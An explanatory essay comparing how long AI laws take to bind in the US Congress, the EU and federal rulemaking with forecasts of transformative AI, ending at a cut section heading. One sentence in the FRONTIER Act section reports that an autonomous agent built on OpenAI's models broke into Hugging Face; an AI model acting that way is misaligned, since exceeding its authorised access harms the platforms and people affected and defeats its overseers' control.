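# How long AI laws take to bind, compared with short AI timelines

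## The two clocks: stages of a law and forecasts of transformative AI

Governments have begun to write laws for the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), but such laws usually take years to bind anyone. A legislature debates the text, and after the vote officials may still have to write detailed rules, hire staff and wait for the dates on which the duties begin. Some forecasters expect transformative AI to arrive before a law proposed today could take effect. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy or the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did. People who think it will probably arrive within about five years are said to have "short timelines".

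If laws cannot bind before transformative AI arrives, legislators, officials and campaigners might do more good by spending some of their limited time elsewhere, for instance on a pause that the companies agree among themselves. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, counts timelines among the field's "strategic parameters", the features of the world that determine which policies are viable. Some people work on legislation and voluntary measures at the same time. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #197*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published an essay in December 2026 on the five parts he thinks AI legislation needs, and in it he also listed steps that Anthropic had taken without waiting for a law.

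### How a law comes to bind

A law can pass through seven stages on the way from an idea on paper to a fine.

1. Draft. A government, a legislator or an official body publishes a text. Consultations and position papers often come earlier, sometimes by years.
2. Passage. The legislature amends the text and votes on it. In the European Union (EU) the Parliament and the Council of national ministers must agree on one version. In the United States both chambers of Congress must do so, and the president normally signs it.
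3. Entry into force. The law now legally exists. Its duties may still lie years off, but the authorities can start to use the powers it gives them.
4. Rules. Many statutes state a duty in general terms and leave an agency to settle the details, such as which AI models count or what a safety report must contain.
5. Enforcer. The government gives the job to an existing authority or sets up a new one, which then needs money, staff and technical skill.
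6. Application. A particular duty starts to bind on its application date. One law can have several of these.
7. First penalty. The authority investigates a company, hears its defence and fines it, and the company may then go to court.

The enforcement date is the day from which an authority may investigate and penalise breaches of a duty. It can fall on the application date, or the legislature can set it later, in which case companies must comply for a while before anyone can penalise them. Lead time runs from the first published draft to the enforcement date. It excludes the consultations before the draft and the wait for a fine, which depends on whether anybody breaks the law and how long the case takes.

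The stages do not simply add up. Passage has to finish before a duty can bind, but after entry into force the agency can write its rules while the government builds the enforcer, and both can happen during whatever waiting period the statute grants to companies. Let P be the time from the draft to entry into force, R the time for the rules, E the time to build the enforcer and D the waiting period. If all three start at entry into force, and enforcement has to wait for the slowest of them, lead time is

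L = P + max(R, E, D)

As a hypothetical example, suppose a law takes 24 months to pass, its rules take 18 months to write, its enforcer takes 12 months to set up, and companies get a 24-month waiting period before they must comply. The lead time is 78 months if these stages run one after another, but 48 months if the last three all start when the law passes. In the second case, cutting the rule-writing from 18 months to six would not shorten the lead time, because companies would still have their 24 months.

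The formula underestimates the delay for new agencies, which must hire people before they can write rules, so part of E comes before R. A legislature can shorten the delay by writing a duty fully into the statute. Such a duty is self-executing, meaning it binds without any further rule, so R is zero. Using an agency that already has inspectors also reduces E to almost nothing.

### What the forecasters predict

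Forecasters rarely predict transformative AI in the sense above, because no one could name the day it arrived. They predict narrower events instead, and a forecast date for one event is weak evidence of when another will happen.

Most of the relevant dates come from three groups. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, revises its forecasts every few months. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when programming will be automated, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when AI research, and then expert work in general, will be automated. Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions, runs two questions on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI about as capable as people across most mental work. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, surveys a panel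 of experts and published its latest dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Source | Event | Date given | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder: an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Median mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Eli Lifland) | Not clearly stated at the time |
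| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, enough to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
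| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI": one system passes a fairly easy set of tests | Median August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system": one system passes a harder set | Median October 2032 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, survey of April–May 2026 | AGI: better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Expert median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

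Top-expert-dominating AI comes closest to transformative AI. The automated coder and the superhuman researcher fall well short of it, but they would speed up AI research, so many forecasters treat them as the last milestones before very rapid change.

The AI Futures dates have shifted a great deal within one year. In April Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts for the automated coder earlier, from late 2029 and early 2032 respectively. One reason was a measure by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and expresses their skill as the length of task they can complete, in human working time. Both had thought this length doubled every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo revised the doubling time to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. The dates changed much less in August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two more methods, one based on how much AI speeds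 up programmers and one on AI companies' revenue, and found that all three gave similar dates. They also made explicit that their forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Halstead put the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. He thought the AI Futures Project's model, which had given 70% and nearly 90%, was too confident.

METR then investigated Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Many forecasters shortened their timelines in response, as Mowshowitz describes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Lifland and colleagues interpret the estimate as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI itself. Even their boldest August forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Their extrapolations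 now put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. They published in a hurry and concede that the modelling may contain errors, but they doubt that any would overturn the main result.

Others accept the direction but dispute the size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and he worries that some people now treat a possibility as the baseline. Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026). He argues that tests such as METR's favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong, and that data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI show far shorter task lengths on messy real work. He adds that OpenAI's figure for tasks completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the short forecasts imply. The two sides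 rely on data from different companies. Naam uses hardly any from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail, while METR's report, which influenced Lifland and colleagues most, covers only Anthropic.

The Metaculus forecast has barely changed. In August 2025 the median answer to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was July 2032, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from November 2027 to December 2041. A copy on Longterm Wiki shows a median of September 2032 for March 2026, and by July the median was October 2032. It moved three months later while the AI Futures Project's forecast moved years earlier, although the July figure predates METR's report. The criteria are demanding. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that repeats them, a single system must, among other things, reliably pass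 a two-hour conversation test against judges who are trying to expose it.

The institute's median year of 2050 is conditional on most of its panel agreeing, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Someone who accepted both figures would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only about 40% (half of 80%), so their unconditional median would be later than 2050.

All these dates can move in the time one law takes to pass, so a legislature may well draft a law under one forecast and vote on it under another. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces Kokotajlo's median from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020, 2030 later that year and 2027 by the end of 2022. The earliest of these medians are reconstructed from odds he gave on slightly different questions, but the change is clearly large. By April 2026,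 his date for the automated coder alone had moved later again, to 2028.

A law that limited the pace of AI development would also delay transformative AI if it took effect early enough. The November forecasts leave out this effect because they assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Complaints that law trails technology are older than AI. Lyria Bennett Moses (2007) and Gary Marchant and co-authors (2011) wrote about the pacing problem, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) defines as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. The paper pairs this problem with a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. A government can steer a technology while it is young but does not yet know what it will do, and by the time the effects are clear,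 the technology is entrenched and hard to change.

A faster legislature would ease the pacing problem but would still face the Collingridge dilemma, which concerns knowledge rather than speed. In practice, easing the first worsens the second, because faster drafting leaves legislators less time to learn about the technology.

More than 100 experts helped to produce the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It says that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, so the technology can change during the policy process. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting on thin evidence may produce useless or harmful rules, but waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations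 agency for telecommunications, makes the same contrast between months and years. Both reports present this contrast as a general observation, and neither measures how many years legislation takes or which stage takes the most time.

In *The closing window for AI governance*, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, Bengüsu Özcan, Jakob Graabak and two co-authors object that the EU AI Act took over three years to pass. They also warn that the Act may be premature and lock institutions into the wrong course. Both complaints can be true, but a faster procedure would address only the delay.

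### The sceptic's argument

From these materials one can build a case against spending effort on AI laws at all.

1. A major AI law takes years to get from its first draft to its enforcement date. Özcan and her co-authors at CFG write that regulatory processes need years to implement while the technology transforms in months.
2. Transformative AI, or an AI that soon leads to it, will probably arrive before those years are up. This is the view of Lifland and colleagues, on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows development.
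3. A law that does not yet bind when that happens will do little to change the outcome. Mowshowitz states the general principle, though not about statutes in particular: a plan that presumes more time than there may be is not a good plan.
4. Expertise and political capital that go into such a law cannot go into measures that might work sooner. Lifland and colleagues, for their part, call for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement.
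5. People who worry about transformative AI should therefore put most of their effort into something other than legislation.

Each of these writers supports part of the argument, but none draws its conclusion. Özcan and her co-authors want governments to hire more technical experts and redesign the policy process so it can adapt faster. The AI Futures Project published proposals for US domestic regulation only months before its November forecast. Mowshowitz includes government action among the things that could lengthen the timelines.

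The main reply is that lead time can be shortened. A legislature can write duties that need no further rules and have an existing authority enforce them, and companies may change their conduct before anyone can fine them. The date of transformative AI is also uncertain, so a law that would bind too late for an arrival in 2027 might still bind in time for one in 2032 or 2050.

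## Passing a statute in the US Congress and the European Union

Passage is the only part of a law's lead time that cannot overlap with any other. In the European Union, most proposals eventually pass. They take about a year and a half on average if Parliament and the Council agree at the first attempt, and over three years otherwise. In the US Congress, at least 97% of bills never become law, so the average time to passage is a poor guide to when a particular bill will pass.

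### The route through Congress

Only members of Congress can introduce bills. A bill's authors sometimes publish a discussion draft for comment first, but it has no legal standing. After a bill is introduced, the chamber refers it to the committee or committees that handle its subjects. The committee's chair decides whether the bill gets a hearing and then a markup, the meeting in which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. The chair faces no deadline, and most bills never get a hearing, according to PolicyRisk's *How a Bill Becomes Law* (2026). An unofficial count, Congress.wiki's *Legislation Success Rates* (2026), lists 14,757 measures introduced in the 119th Congress (January 2025 to January 2027). At the time of the count, 669 had passed the House and 541 the Senate, so at most about 8% had passed either chamber.

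After a bill leaves committee, it needs a vote of the full chamber. In the House, the majority's leaders choose which bills come to a vote, so the Speaker can usually hold a bill back even if most members would support it. The Senate majority leader has similar control over the schedule. Most Senate bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate before the final vote. One party rarely holds 60 seats, so these bills usually need support from both parties. Certain budget bills can pass with a simple majority, but a safety rule for AI developers would be hard to fit into one.

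The two chambers must then agree on the same text and send it to the president. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presenting Measures to the President for Approval*, the president has 10 days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill, but Congress has no deadline for sending it. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

All of this has to happen within one two-year Congress. When a Congress ends, every bill that has not passed lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it and take it back through committee. This happened to a bill on AI innovation and accountability that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar got through committee in the previous Congress. In September 2026 they were still working on its successor and had not released the text, as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting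 guardrails* (2026) reports.

The deadline also produces a rush at the end of the term. Roll Call's *Lawmaking lows?* (2024) reported that the 118th Congress had enacted 106 laws by late October 2024. The Washington Examiner's *Current Congress on track to end as least productive* put the number at 137 with two weeks of the term left, and Legis1, a site that tracks legislation, puts the final total at 274. About three in five of that Congress's laws therefore entered the count in roughly its last ten weeks. Part of the late jump occurs because the official count lags behind the votes, but a bill that hasn't had a floor vote by October can still pass by January.

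### How many bills pass, and how long they take

Members introduced 16,601 measures in the 116th Congress (2019–2021), and 2% became law, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *The work of the 116th Congress*. For the 118th, the share was about 1.4%, based on the Examiner's figure of nearly 19,000 bills and the final total of 274 laws. The average number of bills passed per Congress fell from around 828 in the 1950s to 355 across the five most recent full Congresses, according to Brookings Institution data cited by Roll Call.

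These percentages don't measure the chance that a serious AI bill will pass. Some enacted laws are trivial, such as those that name post offices or authorise commemorative coins, which Pew Research Center classes as ceremonial. Some bills that appear to have failed became law as part of a larger one, and Roll Call notes that laws have grown longer as they have become fewer. Many other bills never had a realistic chance of passing. A bill that the leaders of both parties want therefore has far better odds than 2%, though these figures can't show how much better.

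Bills pass more easily when one party holds the House, the Senate and the presidency, according to *Is this the least productive Congress ever?*, an article by a political scientist in The Conversation. The article also cites evidence that Congress passes more bills in election years, contrary to the common assumption that campaigning halts lawmaking.

State legislatures enact a larger share of AI bills. The tech trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about 12%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

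For the time that successful federal AI measures took, there are some figures from MIT FutureTech, a research group. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, examined 684 federal documents on AI, both proposed and enacted, and found that several of the enacted ones had taken more than a year from proposal to enactment. They give three examples:

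| Provision | Days to enactment | What it does about AI |
|---|---|---|
| A section of a flood-forecasting act | 664 | Lists AI as a possible research priority for a fellowship programme |
| Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act | 445 | Sets up AI training for officials who buy goods and services |
| A section of the Countering Human Trafficking Act of 2021 | 435 | Covers changes to relevant systems and processes |

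These provisions are minor, and none of them restricts an AI company. A hydrology fellowship, for example, is unlikely to face organized opposition. A law that imposed duties on the largest developers would meet much more resistance, so it could well take longer. But Hung and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate long delays and do not give an average, so the typical minor provision may have passed faster.

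The reset also limits the delay that researchers measure. If they count from the introduction of the bill that eventually passes, the result can hardly exceed two years, however long the idea has been around. A proposal that failed in two Congresses and passed in the third could have taken more than four years, but they would count less than two. The 664 days are thus close to the longest delay this method can produce.

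Hung and colleagues compare these delays with the gap between OpenAI's releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which was less than 100 days. At the doubling times Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed in April, METR's measure of task length would grow roughly 30- to 45-fold in 664 days.

### The FRONTIER Act

The Great American AI Act has run into most of these obstacles. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released it as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. For three years, the draft would have overridden, or "preempted", state laws on how developers build AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), published the same day, reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

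The draft was also unwieldy. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it ran to 269 pages and, as a single bill, would have gone to as many as eight House committees, because it covered research funding, school curricula and workforce programmes as well as the safety of the largest models. Its drafters split it into 11 bills so that each committee could work on its own subject, and the House Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it in July. The split let the less controversial parts advance without waiting for the rest, but Obernolte still hoped to recombine the bills for a floor vote in December.

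The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to publish risk plans, undergo independent audits and report incidents. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July with two more members from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The bill came seven weeks after the discussion draft and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

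The timing looked favourable because OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Neither bill reached the floor before the elections. "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte said on 17 September, when he was hoping for a committee hearing in November.

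The main obstacle by then was political. Roll Call reports that in mid-September Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could regulate themselves, and President Trump called the warnings about AI a hoax. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a vote, citing the short time available and other priorities. No bill seemed to have enough support. Johnson's position mattered most for the FRONTIER Act, because he controlled the House floor. Saxena reports that 107 Democrats asked him to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. Late that month, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026), the only AI measure with a plausible chance before the elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs.

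Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November, taking at least 259 seats in the House against 173 and 56 in the Senate against 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Hakeem Jeffries, who cited Trahan's bill in September as an example of his party's work on AI, is due to become Speaker in January.

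These majorities are too small for the Democrats to pass a law alone. In the Senate they are four votes short of the 60 they need to end debate. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so the Democrats would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies openings for bipartisan AI laws but describes their scope and timing as uncertain under divided government. Republicans do vote for some AI-related bills. On 9 November, 73 senators voted to advance a bill that covers the energy costs of data centres, among other things.

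The result also gave Democrats a reason to wait. Rebecca Kern, a reporter quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), said that they could push for stronger safeguards in the new Congress instead of accepting the concessions negotiated in the old one. Trahan is moving in that direction with a revised FRONTIER Act, which she outlined on 19 November. The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas the bill covers, but the revision would let states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

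A stricter bill may thus lose its main Republican sponsor when it needs Republican votes in the Senate. Democrats have not agreed on a single bill or on which committee should lead. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, whom House Democrats elected on 18 November to chair their caucus, is drafting his own bill on testing and audits. Jeffries has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but according to Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their jurisdictions.

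Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the term ends, though in late November it was still in the committee that received it in July. Restrictions on AI chip exports have better prospects. Their supporters want to attach them to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year and which can therefore bring other measures to a floor vote. Johnson and Jeffries both support adding some. This route suits a provision that both leaders already want, and they do not both already want the FRONTIER Act.

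Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by 2 December, as Keith (2026) notes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Unless Congress passes the FRONTIER Act before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse seven months after the first draft. Its sponsors can reuse the text, and they will know more about who objects to what, but the bill will formally have to start again. If they reintroduce it on the first day and it then takes as long as the three provisions from the MIT study, it would pass between March and October 2028, 21 to 29 months after the first draft. Any time needed for rules, staffing or a waiting period would be additional.

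### The route through the European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has a near-monopoly on proposing EU laws, so there are far fewer proposals than in Congress and nearly all have an institution's backing. Each proposal goes to both the Parliament and the Council. In the Parliament, a committee appoints one member to lead the work, negotiates amendments among the political groups and adopts a position for the talks with the Council. In the Council, national officials go through the text line by line until enough governments can support a common position. Negotiators for the two institutions then meet the Commission to settle the final wording in closed meetings called trilogues. The Parliament and the Council must then each approve the deal.

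Under the EU treaties, each round of formal positions is a "reading". The first has no deadline, so a proposal can stay there indefinitely, and nearly all the negotiating happens at this stage. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025), which covers the EU's standard procedure for passing laws, reports that 86% of the proposals adopted in the 2019–2024 term passed at first reading. The other 14% passed early in the second, which usually means that Parliament and the Council had made a deal before the Council formally stated its position. No law has needed a third reading since 2013.

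The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Average length of time taken for files under the OLP* (2024) reports that laws in the same term took an average of 17 months when concluded at first reading and 39 months when concluded at second reading. The overall average, weighted by the share of laws concluded at each reading, is about 20 months.

A contested technology law will probably take longer than that. The European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*, its report on the term, counts 415 adopted laws. About a fifth of them responded to crises: 24 acts on Brexit, 35 on COVID-19 and 30 in support of Ukraine. Many of these passed quickly, and the Parliament attributes the unusually high number of agreements reached without any trilogue (118) to the crises and the need for fast decisions. If we assume the crisis acts took three months each, the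 remaining laws would have averaged about 25 months. The EU AI Act took more than three years.

Some proposals wait longest in the Council. The Women on Boards Directive had been stuck there for ten years before the EU adopted it in that term. Even a completed trilogue does not guarantee a law. The Council twice rejected provisional deals on the coordination of social security, and the proposal carried over to the next Parliament unfinished.

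That last case also shows an advantage the EU has over Congress. A European election interrupts the work and replaces many of the negotiators, but an unfinished proposal does not have to lapse. The next Parliament can continue from the existing text.

### The bills that averages leave out

All the durations above come from proposals that became law. Bills that failed have no date of enactment, so the average excludes them. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by only the members that succeeded. Someone who expects a new bill to take 14 months because successful bills do is assuming that it will pass.

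The more useful quantity is the chance that a bill has become law within a given time t:

chance of being law by time t = p × F(t)

Here p is the chance that the bill ever passes, and F(t) is the share of successful bills that pass within time t. If half of all successful bills pass within 14 months, a bill with a 30% chance of ever passing has a 15% chance of becoming law in that time. Over longer periods that chance rises, but never above 30%.

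The bias is much smaller in the EU. During the 2019–2024 term, 415 proposals became law and the Commission withdrew 43, a success rate of about nine in ten. The European averages still omit pending proposals. The Women on Boards Directive, for example, did not count towards any average during the ten years the Council blocked it.

In Congress a failed bill can come back, which turns a low chance of passage into a long delay. Suppose that its sponsors reintroduce it at the start of every Congress, that it has the same chance q of passing each time, and that it takes m months to pass in the Congress where it succeeds. Each failure costs 24 months, so the average wait in months is

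W = 24 × (1 − q)/q + m

If m, the time a bill takes to pass after its final introduction, is 14 months, a bill with an even chance of passing in each Congress would take 38 months on average. A bill with a one-in-four chance would take 86 months, or more than seven years. Counting only from the final introduction would give 14 months in both cases. Real odds change from one Congress to the next, as the November elections showed, so the formula can only illustrate the size of the error.

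One failure may be enough to delay an AI bill past the short timelines. If the FRONTIER Act lapses in January and its successor fails in the 120th Congress, the next attempt cannot begin until January 2029. That is after mid-2028, the latest date Lifland and colleagues extrapolate for a superhuman AI researcher, but more than three years before October 2032, the Metaculus median for the first general AI system.

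## Turning a US statute into binding rules

When a statute leaves the details to an agency, its duties usually don't bind anyone until the agency has written the rules. Most federal rules take less than two years from the published proposal to the final text, but costly or contested ones often take longer. An agency can also spend years on a proposal before publishing it. A first rule on how frontier developers must test their models would probably be contested, and its drafters would have few precedents to copy.

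### From the statute to the effective date

Most rules go through notice-and-comment rulemaking, which Congress set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, and its *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) divides rulemaking into three phases: deciding to write a rule, developing the proposal and developing the final text. In the first phase, officials gather data, compare options and ask their managers for approval. It has no clear start, and officials told GAO that staff sometimes work on an issue for years before the rulemaking officially begins.

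Lawyers, economists and technical experts then draft the proposal and a preamble explaining the reasons for it. If the rule is "economically significant", which generally means an effect on the economy of $100 million or more a year, they must also analyse its costs and benefits and compare it with feasible alternatives. Rules that raise novel legal or policy issues also count as significant, whatever their economic effect, though the analysis can be lighter. A first rule on frontier AI would almost certainly fall into one of these groups.

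Other laws add to the work. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency that wants to make companies supply new information must announce the plan, take comments on it and get approval from the White House budget office. A requirement for AI developers to submit incident reports or safety plans would probably need this approval. Officials told GAO that complying with this Act and one that protects small businesses took more of their resources than complying with the requirements the budget office had added since 2003.

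Before publication, a significant proposal goes to OIRA, the White House office that reviews such rules. OIRA checks the draft against the president's priorities and shows it to other agencies, and it generally has 90 days to finish. Of the 16 rules that GAO examined in detail, OIRA reviewed 12, and its reviews led to changes in 10. In four of those 10, the changes affected the binding text. One of these changes cut the time that makers of dietary supplements had to keep reserve samples from three years to two.

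The 90 days cover only part of the delay that OIRA can cause. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), a post on an environmental law blog, notes that OIRA may also get involved informally before the formal process starts, and that agencies spend time preparing to defend their drafts against it. Only the formal review leaves a measurable record. The other four rules in GAO's sample came from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), an independent agency then exempt from OIRA review. In February 2025, President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their significant rules too, so Congress can no longer avoid the review by assigning a rule to one of them.

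The agency then publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official daily publication, and invites comments. It has to respond to the important ones, revise the text and update its analysis. If the rule is significant, it also has to send the draft to OIRA again.

A final rule generally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. For major rules, a category close to "economically significant", the Congressional Review Act extends the wait to 60 days so that Congress can reject a rule before companies spend money on complying. GAO's *Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains that the 60 days start only once the Federal Register has published the rule and both chambers have received a paper copy. Agencies set the effective date too early for 119 of the 462 major rules they issued between January 2021 and January 2025. Congress has overturned 42 rules under the Act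 since 1996. The wait adds only two months, although an agency can give companies longer to comply.

Companies can sue once the rule is final, and a court may suspend it while the case continues. Many courts apply "hard look" review, which requires the agency to justify its choices in great detail. Courts can also strike down a final rule that the proposal did not adequately foreshadow. Agencies therefore have a strong reason to get the text nearly finished before they publish the proposal, which is one reason the early phases take so long. The foreshadowing requirement is also awkward for AI rules, because an agency that learns something important about new models during the comment period may have to publish a second proposal before it can use the information.

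Until 2024, judges accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable, under a doctrine named after the 1984 case *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024, and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. The ruling adds no step to the procedure, but it gives companies that challenge a rule better odds in court, so agencies have a reason to prepare more carefully. A statute on AI would be especially open to such challenges because terms such as "frontier developer" have no settled legal meaning. Congress can reduce the problem by expressly letting the agency define a term, for instance by letting it set the compute threshold. Courts must still respect that kind of delegation, within limits.

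### How long rules take

Estimates of the average time a rule takes run from eight months to more than five years, largely because researchers have timed different things. GAO randomly selected 16 significant rules that four agencies finished between January 2006 and May 2008, and asked the agencies when work on each began. Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for stronger regulation, based *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016) on the Unified Agenda, the list of planned rules that agencies publish twice a year. O'Connell's *Political Cycles of Rulemaking* (2008) used the same lists to time rules at ten large agencies.

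A 2010 study by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee covers 14,495 rules from every federal agency. The law professor Cary Coglianese summarises it in *In Search of Slowness*, published in The Regulatory Review. Yackee and Yackee's 2012 study, *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, traces 2,718 rules of the Interior Department, which manages public land and wildlife. *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, by their main critic, Pierce (2012), relies on a study in which Wendy Wagner and two co-authors examined 90 rulemakings at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

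| Study | Rules | Clock starts | Time to the final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2009 | 16 significant rules from four agencies | When the agency thinks it began work | Just over 4 years on average, from about 1 to nearly 14 |
| Public Citizen, 2016 | Economically significant rules over about 20 years | Before the proposal, estimated from the Unified Agenda | 2.4 years on average; 4.4 with an advance notice |
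| Wagner and co-authors, cited by Pierce | 90 EPA rulemakings | Start of work on the proposal | 4 years to the proposal, then 1.5 more, on average |
| Yackee and Yackee 2010, described in The Regulatory Review | 14,495 rules begun in 1988–2006, all agencies | Proposed rule | Most well within 2 years |
| Yackee and Yackee, 2012 | Interior Department rules, 1976–1990 | Proposed rule | 65% within 1 year, about 90% within 2 |
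| O’Connell, 2008 | Ten agencies, 1983–2003 | Proposed rule | Averages from 244 days (Commerce) to 761 days (Health and Human Services) |

Much of the gap arises because the studies measure from different starting points. Those that give the shortest times start from the proposed rule, after much of the work is done. In most of GAO's 16 cases, the agency spent at least as long developing the proposal as on everything after it. From proposal to final rule, GAO's cases took between half a year and nearly five years, much closer to what O'Connell and the Yackees found.

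Estimates of how long rulemaking takes also depend on which rules are included. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) counts over 27,000 rules between January 2013 and January 2025, of which 1,177, or 4%, were major. A study of all rules therefore mostly reflects rules with modest effects. Public Citizen found that economically significant rules took 41% longer than the average rule.

The time from start to finish also varies widely by agency. In GAO's sample, the four SEC rules took just over a year on average, the transport rules just over three years, the EPA rules five and a half, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules seven. These averages are rough because each covers only four rules, and GAO warns that the sample does not represent all rules. One FDA rule, on the labels that doctors read, took more than 13 years. The average for all 16 rules is just over four years, but without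 that rule it falls to about three and a half.

American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, objects that Public Citizen's method assumes work on a rule begins three months before the rule first appears in the Unified Agenda. The Agenda often comes out late, so this assumption can make a rulemaking look months longer than it was. The think tank also says Public Citizen excluded some very short rulemakings, which would raise the average further. But if staff worked on a rule for years before listing it, the method doesn't count those years.

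Public Citizen's figure of 4.4 years is for rules that began with an advance notice, an optional stage in which the agency asks the public for information before it drafts a rule. These rules took twice as long as economically significant rules without one. An agency that had never regulated AI might well want this stage. The notice probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because agencies tend to use it for hard problems that would have taken longer anyway.

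According to Public Citizen, delays were growing. Economically significant rules finished in 2015 took 3.4 years on average, and those finished in the first half of 2016 took 3.8 years. But a yearly average also rises when an agency completes a very old rule. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which averaged 12.5 years for its economically significant rules, had just finished one on silica dust after more than 19 years.

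All these figures cover only finished rules, so they have the same survivorship bias as the averages for bills. About 12% of the Interior Department's proposals after 1975 never became final rules, and the Yackees left those proposals out when they measured delay.

R, the time for rules in the lead-time formula, should be measured from the date the statute enters into force. None of the studies does exactly that, but GAO and Public Citizen come closest for the kind of rule a frontier AI law would need. They suggest roughly two and a half to four years, with a serious chance of more. The 18 months assumed in the first lead-time example would be fast for such a rule.

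### The dispute over "ossification"

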